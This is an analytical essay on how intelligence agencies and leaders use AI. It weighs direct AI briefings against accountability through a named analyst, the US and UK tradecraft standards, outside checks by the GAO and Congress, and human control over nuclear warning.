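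Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the report on 28 October. In their letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they first ask whether he had been seeking advice from Grok at all. A page later, they state as fact that he consulted Grok but not Congress about Venezuela. The letter usefully sets out the objections to what Trump is said to have done, but it adds no new evidence that he did it.

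There is also no indication that Grok had access to classified intelligence in that session. The question was about public opinion, and a model could answer it from news reports. If the official is right, the case is evidence that a president was willing to question an AI about a military operation, but it doesn't show how well such a system would handle secret material.

### Escaping an agency's filter

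The best argument for a leader questioning an AI personally is that agencies have their own views. Analysts choose which reports to include and how strongly to word them, and a president who distrusts the agency cannot easily see what it left out. The president could get the evidence against the agency's conclusion from an AI system connected to the underlying reporting, without the agency's permission.

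Supporters can cite the CIA's own leadership on this point. In February 2026 the agency announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised because they fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the products while reviewing hundreds of finished reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed with the board.

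How much this helps the argument depends on who was right about the 19 products. If the board was right, political views had got through the CIA's own reviews, sometimes for years. But the board advises the president and Ratcliffe is the president's appointee, so a sceptic could take the announcement as a sign of political pressure on analysts. Either way, the retractions were possible because the CIA had kept the reports and could check them against written standards. An answer that a president reads in a chat window and then closes may never be reviewed in that way.

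Replacing the agency with a chatbot does not remove filtering either. A company chose the model's training material and wrote its instructions, and it can change both. Raskin and Garcia pointed to July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler after Musk had ordered changes to stop it giving "politically correct" answers. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* quotes a coalition of more than 30 public interest groups that alleged "persistent and escalating failures" in the chatbot's accuracy and neutrality. These complaints concern one product, and its competitors may do better. Still, a president who turned to a chatbot to avoid the CIA's opinions would be relying on a company's choices, and would probably know less about those choices than about the agency's.

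### No dissent, no sources and nobody to ask

The main objection to a leader questioning an AI alone is that the leader gets an answer without the outside specialists and the briefer who normally support an intelligence judgement. Grok's reported answer about Venezuela came with neither, and the man whose company made the chatbot was in the room.

The answer shows why dissent matters, even though it seems to have been correct. It was fairly safe to predict that many people would celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler. The prediction did not cover what the armed forces would do, who would govern afterwards or how many people would die in the attack. The Venezuelan government put the death toll at about 100, according to Lidovky.cz. An analyst who heard the president's question might have said that street celebrations were not the main concern. A chatbot can raise such points too, but it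 is more likely to just answer the question it was given, and Trump may have concluded from one correct answer that the tool was better than it is.

Supporters can fairly reply that sourcing and dissent are partly matters of design. Engineers can build a system that attaches the underlying report to every claim, and they can instruct it to set out the best case against its own answer. These features would improve on a commercial chatbot. They would still not provide a full second opinion, because the same model would write both the answer and the objection from the same documents, and it could misread a document the same way both times.

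Responsibility is harder to build into these systems. Raskin and Garcia warned of influence from "unknown and unaccountable third parties". MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they asked, among other things, whether the companies can keep or read the White House's questions and answers or use them to train models, and what controls exist for logging and auditing staff conversations. Secrecy is one concern, since a question about capturing a foreign president could reveal the plan to anyone able to read the log. The records also matter for responsibility, but even a complete log would not identify a person who had judged the answer sound before the leader acted on it.

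A compromise that keeps most of the speed would be to give the leader the answer at once and send a copy of the whole exchange to an analyst, who would have to correct any errors within a set time. This would work for a question about a military build-up that will take weeks, but not if the leader orders a strike ten minutes after getting the answer.

### What a label leaves out

The NGA's label is the main publicly described safeguard for direct delivery. It is useful because readers will probably question a report less if they believe an analyst has checked it. But the label only shows how the report was made, which is only loosely connected to how likely it is to be wrong, and a commander deciding whether to act mostly needs to know the likelihood of error. A model that counts large ships in clear weather may be right almost every time, while one that looks for camouflaged launchers may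 often mistake shadows for vehicles, yet the products of both would be labeled "machine-generated GEOINT".

A warning label reserved for products that no human had handled also would not have helped much in either of the failures in the Iran war. An analyst had handled the false report on the Chinese ship, so the label would not have applied, although a more detailed matrix might have shown that a chatbot had supplied the finding. The error at Minab was an old database entry made by people.

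Supporters can answer that the NGA should print the error rate on the label. The agency already has some of what it would need to do this. Whitworth said in his keynote that it had started a programme to accredit geospatial AI models and had developed criteria for a "model card", a document that typically summarises what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. If testers found that three in ten of a model's launcher alerts were false, the agency could print that rate on each alert, and the commander could decide whether a seven-in-ten chance was enough for the action being considered. Few human analysts attach a measured error rate to their reports.

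This is a good reply for simple detections, as long as the agency prints the right number. A model can raise false alarms or miss real launchers. A commander who receives an alert needs to know how many alerts are false, while one who is reassured by the absence of alerts needs to know how many launchers the model misses. Either figure would hold only for conditions like those in the test, and an adversary could quickly make it wrong by changing its camouflage. A single rate would be much less informative for a page of written analysis, where one sentence may be well supported and the next invented.

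Printing the figures would also require the agency to measure and publish accuracy as diligently as it does speed. In the same keynote, Whitworth said the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the models reached their conclusions, and he reported that their time lag had improved by 80 percent. When he spoke, in May 2025, the NGA had accredited two models.

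## The case for a named analyst behind every judgement

Defenders of the named analyst want an identifiable person behind every judgement that reaches a leader. They would let AI search files, translate intercepts, draft paragraphs and criticise drafts, but the analyst would decide what the evidence means and answer for the conclusion. Without an analyst, a commander could learn from an error rate printed on a label how often a model is wrong about launchers, but would have no one to ask about the launcher on the screen.

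*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), keeps American intelligence staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. But an agency could comply by holding an officer accountable for a report whose conclusions came entirely from a model. McMahon, a senior American intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, had already proposed a stricter rule in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). Under that rule, analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

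### Answering a leader's questions

Suppose the report on the invented freighter reaches an admiral, who asks why the wording is "probably" and not "almost certainly". The analyst can answer that the crates are the right size but nobody has seen inside one. If the admiral asks what would change that view, the analyst might name a shipping record showing that the port had ordered pumps. The admiral can learn something even if the analyst hesitates.

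A chatbot will also answer such questions at any hour. But it writes explanations the same way it writes everything else, by selecting likely text, so its explanation may not describe what led it to write "probably". McMahon cites guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that a system's explanations should correctly reflect how it produced its output, but a language model's explanations are not guaranteed to do so.

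Analysts rationalise too, and their accounts of how they reached a judgement may be tidier than the truth. But there is usually more to check an analyst's account against than an AI system's, such as notes, earlier drafts and the colleagues who disagreed. A system that logged its searches and intermediate steps would reduce this difference.

### Blame and vindication

The argument from accountability is that people check their work more carefully when they will have to answer for it. An analyst who signs a careless report can lose a promotion or a job, and one whose warning proves right will probably get a better hearing next time. An agency can retrain or withdraw a model that makes mistakes, but that gives nobody a personal reason to check the current report.

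Blame can also make analysts timid. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That rule would be unnecessary if fear of blame only made people careful. The directive also protects analysts by letting them complain in confidence to an ombuds, an independent official, if they think someone has distorted an assessment to suit a policy. If an official rewrites an AI model's instructions for the same purpose, nobody can complain until a person notices the change.

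*After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, takes the opposing view that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable, and so improvable, "for the first time in history". That overstates the novelty, since anyone can score a human analyst's past judgements if they were clear enough. Still, an agency that tests a model on thousands of old questions may learn more about the model's reliability than it knows about that of most of its staff. Those scores would help the agency choose a system, but they would not determine who is responsible for a false report about a particular ship.

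### Knowing what was left out

Most of what an analyst reads never appears in the report. The analyst who wrote the freighter assessment may know that cloud spoiled Wednesday's satellite pass, that an agent's account was too unreliable to use, and that a colleague elsewhere thinks the crates hold radar parts. The analyst can bring up any of this if the admiral seems about to act on too little evidence. A language model works from the passages its search returned, so its answer cannot include a warning about a file that the search missed or access rules blocked, unless the software reports the gap.

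Defenders of the named analyst concede that this argument is much weaker once AI does the searching. An analyst who reads only the twenty passages a model selected knows very little about the other files. To keep the advantage, the analyst needs to see what the system searched for and what it discarded, and to run some searches independently.

### Directive 203, item by item

Congress required common standards for analysis in 2004, after a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. ODNI established them in 2007, and its director approved them again in 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The last of the five broad standards requires analysts to follow nine more detailed "tradecraft" standards. Directive 203, which sets out the standards, does not require the analyst's name to appear on the report, so the "named" analyst is someone the agency can identify,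 though the reader may see only the agency's name.

An Air Force intelligence unit has asked how to verify that a language model complies with these standards, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The verdicts below are based on how the models work, not on test results, and assume that a model writes a report from an agency's documents and nobody reviews it. "Appears to" means that the text can look compliant whether or not it is.

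| Requirement | Does a model's report meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Appears to | An even tone can hide a slant from the training or from the question |
| Independent of political consideration | Appears to | The model has no career to protect, but whoever writes its instructions can steer it |
| Timely | Yes | It can produce a draft in minutes |
| Based on all available sources | Fails | It can search more files than a person, but the directive also expects someone to identify gaps and work with collectors to fill them |
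| Describes the quality of sources | Appears to | It can repeat a recorded warning about a source, but may miss a problem that nobody has written down |
| Explains uncertainty | Appears to | It can use the approved words without the right odds behind them |
| Separates information, assumptions and judgements | Appears to | It can put them under separate headings and still present a guess as a reported fact |
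| Analyses alternatives | Appears to | It lists alternatives easily but may weigh them badly |
| Addresses the reader's needs | Yes | It can do this if someone tells it what the reader is deciding |
| Argues clearly and logically | Appears to | Its prose is usually clear, which makes a missing step harder to notice |
| Explains changes from earlier reports | Appears to | Its wording can change between two attempts without any new evidence |
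| Makes accurate judgements | Fails in part | It may be right, but the directive also wants readers to receive the message the analyst intended, and there is no analyst |
| Uses visual information well | Yes | It can make a suitable chart or map, though a polished one may suggest too much certainty |

McMahon reasoned through two of these requirements in detail but did not test a tool. In his example, a surveillance team watches an espionage suspect drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. An AI tool would have to report those actions separately from any claim that the driver was evading surveillance, and cite a source for treating such driving as evasive. If a later report showed that somebody else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusions about the suspect. McMahon thought AI tools might well be able to do all this.

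Engineers can make software quote its sources exactly, but unstated assumptions are harder to control, and some proposals would make them harder still. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), written by three current and former CIA strategists in a personal capacity, predicts that AI will combine sources and "synthesize new data to fill gaps". Directive 203 requires analysts to state an assumption when it bridges an important gap. Unless synthetic data was still clearly marked when it reached the reader, a commander could mistake it for a satellite observation. *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and predicts that handling sources and making judgements will merge into "a single operation". An editor would then struggle to check the judgements against the sources.

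*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that models produce many alternative hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. It also warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. A list of five explanations for the crates is little help if the analyst cannot tell which ones the evidence rules out.

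### What "likely" means in Washington and London

Directive 203 gives each approved probability term a range. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for the country's analysts, publishes a similar scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, developed the original version in the early 2000s.

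| American terms | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
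| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar but not interchangeable. An American analyst would call a 42 percent chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". If a model summarises an American report for a British minister and keeps the word "unlikely", the minister could take it to mean a different range of probabilities than the analyst intended.

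Both countries also separate likelihood from confidence. An analyst may think an event likely on the basis of a single poor source, and readers need to know both the likelihood and how weak the evidence is. Directive 203 forbids stating a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, because readers confuse the two. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

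A language model may follow these rules more consistently than people do. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. But a model or an analyst can use the approved words and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated odds don't match the outcomes. If an agency collects a hundred judgements that it called "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should turn out true. The agency therefore has to check the judgements of both models and analysts against what happened.

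### Directive 206 and the trail of sources

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered note each time a judgement depends on a source, so that readers can find and judge the evidence. Software can do the clerical part very well, filling in the date, classification and identifying number from the agency's records. But a model may still cite a report that does not support the sentence, so that its note only appears to comply with the directive.

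The directive also calls for the most original source available in a usable form. A model can easily fail to cite that source, because a search tool returns the passages that best match a question, and a summary often matches better than the intercept it summarises. If three summaries rest on one intercept, the model may cite all three and create the circular reporting that analysts try to avoid.

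Analysts must also describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its age or the chance of deception. They must take the description of an intelligence source from the original document and explain any substantial change. A model that shortens "a source with indirect access, whose reporting we cannot confirm" to "a source" breaks this rule without leaving any sign of it. ODNI also strongly encourages a statement on how good the sources are as a group and which ones really corroborate each other. A model can write a plausible statement, but getting it right requires knowing whether two agents got their story from the same person, and that may not be in the files.

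Software should do best at record-keeping. If an analyst cites a short-lived source, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. The directive gives a chat transcript as an example. Agencies must also keep the finished report with its sources. Saving an AI session and the passages it used is simple if logging is turned on.

These rules cover only the types of report agencies have designated, and an answer in a chat window is probably not one of them. Directive 206 also defines a disseminated product as one the agency has "reviewed or validated", so a machine-generated product that nobody has looked at may fall outside the sourcing rules, unless the agency counts its approval of the model as validation.

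ODNI has begun to fill in some of the detail. Federal News Network reported that a standard from December 2024 tells agencies how to cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, neither directive had explained how analysts should document their use of an AI tool in such work. The newer standard covers open sources, so it would not by itself govern the use of a chatbot to read secret intercepts.

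### Joint assessment in Britain

British practice relies less on a single author. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the assessments that go to the prime minister and other senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Committee then reviews and endorses them. Its members are senior representatives from across government, and its chair is also the head of the organisation.

This arrangement is good at finding what a draft left out, because each department can add what it knows. A minister can also question the chair. But it is harder to blame or vindicate anyone when a whole committee has endorsed the wording. The British example suggests that a judgement does not need a single owner, as long as people who have examined it can defend it. AI could weaken that protection even if the procedure stayed the same. If several departments used the same model to prepare their comments, their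 agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

The British rules on evidence resemble the American ones. PHIA (2025) requires analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement and on information that contradicts it. Analysts should also record their methods. The standards do not mention AI, but this record would sensibly include any model the analysts used and the instructions they gave it. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, separately commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to tell senior decision-makers that AI has contributed to what they are reading.

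### The CIA's AI coworkers

Ellis has promised that the CIA's AI "coworkers" won't "do the thinking for our analysts". In the same speech, he said they would help draft key judgements and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, Defense One reported. The AI coworkers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor.

Having a model draft the key judgements weakens the promise that a named analyst stands behind each one. Key judgements are the few sentences that give a report's conclusions, and a busy leader may read nothing else. An analyst who writes "probably carrying missile parts" has to choose "probably" over words that imply different odds, while an analyst who reviews the same sentence in a model's draft can approve it after finding nothing wrong. It would be safer for the analyst to write the key judgements first and then use the model to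 look for flaws in them.

Checking drafts against the standards seems a better use of a model. It can quickly find a missing citation or a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood. But editors may wrongly treat a clean result as proof that the evidence is sound.

ODNI's AI directive requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" what they receive, with exceptions for security and operational reasons. Once every analyst works with AI, that notice could apply to nearly every report. It would be more useful if it distinguished spelling corrections from conclusions that came from a model.

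### When managing agents stops being authorship

Ellis forecasts that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Grunspan and colleagues describe a similar progression, in which officers first check AI output and use it in their own decisions, then later concentrate on oversight, strategy and final decisions.

Senior officials already put their authority behind reports they did not write, but they can call in the person who weighed the evidence. An officer who manages AI agents may have no such person to consult.

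An officer with ten agents that each produced four assessments a day would have twelve minutes for each assessment in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to catch an odd sentence, but not to read the intercepts behind the assessment and consider what else they might mean. With only two assessments a day, the officer could spend four hours on each and might reasonably claim to be the author of both, even if agents had found every document and written every paragraph.

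The number of agents therefore matters less than what the officer does with the evidence. An officer is still the author if they have examined the main sources, could have reached a different conclusion, and can say what would change their mind. An officer who approves a report because the agents have usually been right is vouching for a system. The agency can still discipline that officer, but the officer will not be able to explain much to the admiral and will not know what the agents left out.

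Even a conscientious analyst may come to find it hard to separate what a tool suggested from what they think themselves. McMahon warns of this difficulty and adds that analysts may not know that AI produced some of the findings they build on.

### Signatures under time pressure

The main objection to requiring a named analyst is that the signature can become a formality. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* points out that analysts may receive a machine's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to respond, for someone to validate the sources, or for approval. Leaders will press analysts to sign faster, and the easiest way to do that is to read less. McMahon cites studies in which office workers using AI fell "asleep at the wheel" and let the tool's judgement replace their own.

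Written standards can become a formality in the same way. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft may become "performative", but it supports modernising the standards by adding records of the data, prompts and choice of model behind AI-assisted work. Directive 206 also allows an agency in a crisis to issue a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later, by which time a commander may have acted on it.

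Defenders can reply that agencies should let analysts sign a report only after checking named sources. Release software could hold a report until the analyst had opened the source behind each key judgement, marked the passage that supports it and recorded any evidence against it. Supervisors could occasionally insert a false citation to see whether analysts notice. Checking sources in this way would probably have stopped the report on the Chinese ship.

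At five minutes a source, the check would take 75 minutes for a report with five key judgements and three sources for each. There is time for this before a morning briefing or a decision about a freighter that sails in two days. A targeting cell that allows 72 seconds for each decision cannot do it, and adding an analyst's name to its output would give commanders false assurance. The 75 minutes would cover only the sources that the report cites, so the analyst would need more time to look for what the system had missed.

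## The case for outside checks before leaders rely on AI

An analyst who checks every source behind a report may catch a false citation, but will not learn how often the AI system makes such mistakes or whether this month's version is worse than last month's. Finding this out requires testing the system itself. The agency that bought the system is badly placed to be its only judge, because its officials have promised results and will look foolish if it fails. Advocates of outside checks therefore want independent testers to judge the system before leaders rely on it. They also hold that some decisions, above all those about nuclear weapons, should not rest on AI findings at all.

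Most outside checks on secret systems come from other parts of the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. An inspector general works inside a department but is supposed to investigate it independently, and reports to both Congress and the department's head. The Pentagon also has an operational testing office, separate from the programmes it tests. All of these offices have staff with security clearances, while most universities and newspapers do not.

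### The GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The GAO published a study on 14 October 2026 that gives advocates of outside checks their best public evidence. The request came from a Senate report on the 2025 defence authorisation bill, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to an NPR story carried in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

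The GAO compared the projects with six tenets for "responsible AI" from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are not a formal department instruction, though people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after its release.

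The six who reported risks are probably the least worrying, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The answers about monitoring matter more for intelligence, because without monitoring an agency may not notice when an adversary's new camouflage has made a model less accurate. The four misaligned projects could be expensive to fix, because the requirements tell engineers what to build. Czyz said some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this.

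The survey is too small and relies too heavily on officials' own answers to show how common these problems are across 300 projects. It also measured whether teams followed a process, and a team could follow all six tenets and still release a model that mistakes pumps for centrifuge parts.

The GAO also found shortcomings in the office in charge of responsible AI at the Pentagon. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. In February, the division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council where different parts of the department were supposed to compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had got in the way, including writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties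 they had during that period.

The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, which were to give the council a charter with set duties and a meeting schedule, and to address the staff shortage. But officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being restructured. The GAO told NPR that the department had made neither change by 22 October, only eight days after the study came out.

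The GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, so it asked Congress to consider enforcing two older recommendations. These call for the Pentagon to spell out which organisations do what on AI, and to make someone responsible for identifying its AI workforce, with a timeline for doing so. FEDweek reported that without a definition of an AI worker, the Pentagon could not say which positions require AI skills. The Pentagon does sometimes act on GAO advice. In March 2024 it issued guidance for reviewing its AI strategy every year, which GAO auditors accepted as meeting an earlier recommendation.

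### What members of Congress have asked for

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations in September 2026, after CNN disclosed the false report on the Chinese ship. They are the leading Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels. Warner's office had already published letters in March that described a "troubling disregard" for AI safeguards at the Pentagon.

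In the September letter, the senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general "unrestricted access" to information on the ship report and the Minab strike. According to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, they wanted the same access to any failures that have not become public. This may be their most useful request, because nobody outside the government can tell whether the two known cases are rare. They also asked for immediate investigations and more openness than usual about the results.

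The letter adds no evidence about either incident. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. The senators also wrote that targeting platforms have "repeatedly" produced false results, which goes further than the public record. They wanted strong standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but no agency could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. An inspector could more usefully check whether an agency measures its errors and how fast it withdraws a false report.

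No inspector general is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into either incident since then. In October the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, named seven challenges for the coming year, including fraud, China and the defence industry. None of the headings listed in ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* mentions AI. LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that his office began a large audit of contracts, loans and company stakes in November. The audit includes AI deals, but it will examine whether officials followed the law and resisted improper influence, so even if it finds no wrongdoing, the systems could still give false answers.

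The DoD Inspector General's office has experience with the subject. Its 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* work on governance and purchasing was meant to assess how well the Pentagon's AI office was developing strategy and policy.

Democrats have questioned whether the inspector general is still independent enough for such work. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the removal of the previous inspector general, Robert Storch, could politicise the department (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Warns Hegseth Against Going After Former Joint Chiefs Chairman General Milley*). House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected to Hegseth's later overhaul of the office. Even so, the inspector general's office found in 2026 that the Pentagon had defunded work to protect civilians in war and had potentially broken federal law, according to *Warren,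 Colleagues Press Hegseth on Pentagon Gutting Civilian Protection Efforts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Garcia wrote to President Trump about his reported use of Grok. According to FedScoop, they asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the White House saves AI conversations, what its supplier contracts contain, who can access the data and how it detects violations of its rules. They also asked about any earlier chatbot incidents that had raised concerns. They argued that the president's questions and the chatbot's answers are official records under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, and so belong to the public. Saving them would help a later investigator find out what the president had read, but it would not stop him from acting on a false answer.

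It is not publicly known whether the White House gave the briefing. As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could only request it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control next year. If the two men become chairs of their committees, as the senior members of a new majority usually do, they will be able to issue subpoenas.

### The Senate's draft rules for military AI

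Congress could also make some checks compulsory. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules as largely based on a bill from Senators Reed and Coons. They do not seem intended to stop military use of AI, since the committee's Republican majority accepted them and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

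The draft would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This testing would be an outside check, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

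The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially valuable for intelligence, where a false report that someone catches in time leaves no visible damage and is easily forgotten. A record of the Chinese ship case could have warned other commands months before CNN reported it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) similarly urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases.

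These rules less clearly cover a report like the one on the ship. The Arms Control Association's account describes them as rules for weapons and the use of force. The records of target selection would probably help investigators in a case like Minab, where software processed a list of targets. But an analyst who asks a chatbot about cargo is not selecting a target, even if someone later sends armed personnel because of the answer. No provision in that account requires anyone to check an AI-assisted intelligence report before its release.

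Congress may also change or drop the rules before they become law. In November the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

### AI and nuclear warning

Nuclear warning means detecting an attack and telling leaders what kind it is. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and if missiles seem to be on their way, he may have just minutes to decide. A false finding could therefore do more harm here than anywhere else in intelligence, and leaders would have very little time to catch it.

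Several governments and officials have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The commitments below come from Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), and the Arms Control Association's account of the Senate draft. They differ in whether they cover only the decision to launch or also the information behind it.

| Commitment | What it covers | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
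|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper at the UN, 2022 | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes, but it does not mention AI |
| Agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human judgement in authorising and carrying out a launch; not binding | No |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out an order | Not expressly |
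| General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, March 2025 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill | Ban on using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No |

Governments have found it harder to agree on the word "informing". Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, points out that an early draft of an American-sponsored declaration on military AI used the same phrase as the 2022 paper. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Even where the word is included, it may have little effect, because an officer who forwards an AI system's finding without checking it is arguably a human in the loop.

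Suppose that, during a crisis, an image model flags a rival's mobile missile launchers as having left their bases. A language model summarises intercepted messages and leaves out the word "exercise". An analyst uses both results in an assessment that the rival is preparing to strike, and the president reads it in the morning. That night, radar picks up an ambiguous signal. The officers on duty have never used AI and the president makes the decision himself, so nobody has broken the Biden-Xi agreement. But the assessment has made him much more likely to interpret the signal as an attack.

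Shanahan calls such effects indirect pathways and warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they believe. Errors can pass from one system to the next, and people under extreme stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An enemy could also try to cause such errors, for example with a faked recording of a leader or false messages meant to set off warning indicators.

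In 2025 Shanahan considered language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, so that judgement may need retesting. Regardless of whether it still holds, he wants officials to state explicitly whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment used to develop nuclear options. He also wants experts to trace how AI in ordinary weapons, sensors and intelligence systems could affect nuclear decisions, and to start before a crisis because there may be no time during one.

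Outside testing has limits for AI used in nuclear command. Shanahan argues that no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are necessary but not sufficient. People can build up a record of how well a model counts ships, but not of how well a system performs in nuclear war, and good test results on other tasks would give the president little reason to trust it there. This is the best argument for keeping some decisions free of AI findings altogether.

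A complete ban would be hard to carry out, because AI already helps process the images and intercepts that feed general assessments of a rival. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter the nuclear field indirectly. A narrower rule may be more realistic. It would let officers treat an AI finding as a reason to look more closely, but not as confirmation of an attack. When briefing the president, they would have to say which evidence came straight from radars and satellites and which had passed through a model.

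Direct use of AI in nuclear command may also be closer than official promises suggest. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But six months earlier, Cotton had told Congress of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", a passage Hays quotes. Cotton may have meant maintenance or planning software, but his statement at least shows interest.

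People and older computers have also raised false nuclear alarms, and Shanahan accepts that AI could make early warning more consistent and help states verify arms control agreements. But even accurate detection can be dangerous. If a country fears that its rival's AI can find all its hidden launchers and submarines, it may want to fire its missiles before it loses them. An outside test of accuracy would not remove that fear, and a good result might increase it.

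### Delay, competition and secrecy

Opponents of further checks argue that delay also harms people. At SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable" and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". After Minab, Palantir added functions to its software that flag reasons to disqualify a target. Commanders would have had to wait six months for those functions if they had gone through a six-month review. Suppliers also replace their models so often that a slow review might approve a version that nobody uses any more.

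A GAO study of weapons testing offers a partial answer. It compared Pentagon policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early and test repeatedly during development. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the auditors thought doing the same would speed up the Pentagon's deliveries. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of their 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The study concerned weapons in general. The same approach could suit AI models if outsiders kept test questions ready to run on each new version, though it would not help much with a new tool that a commander needs immediately.

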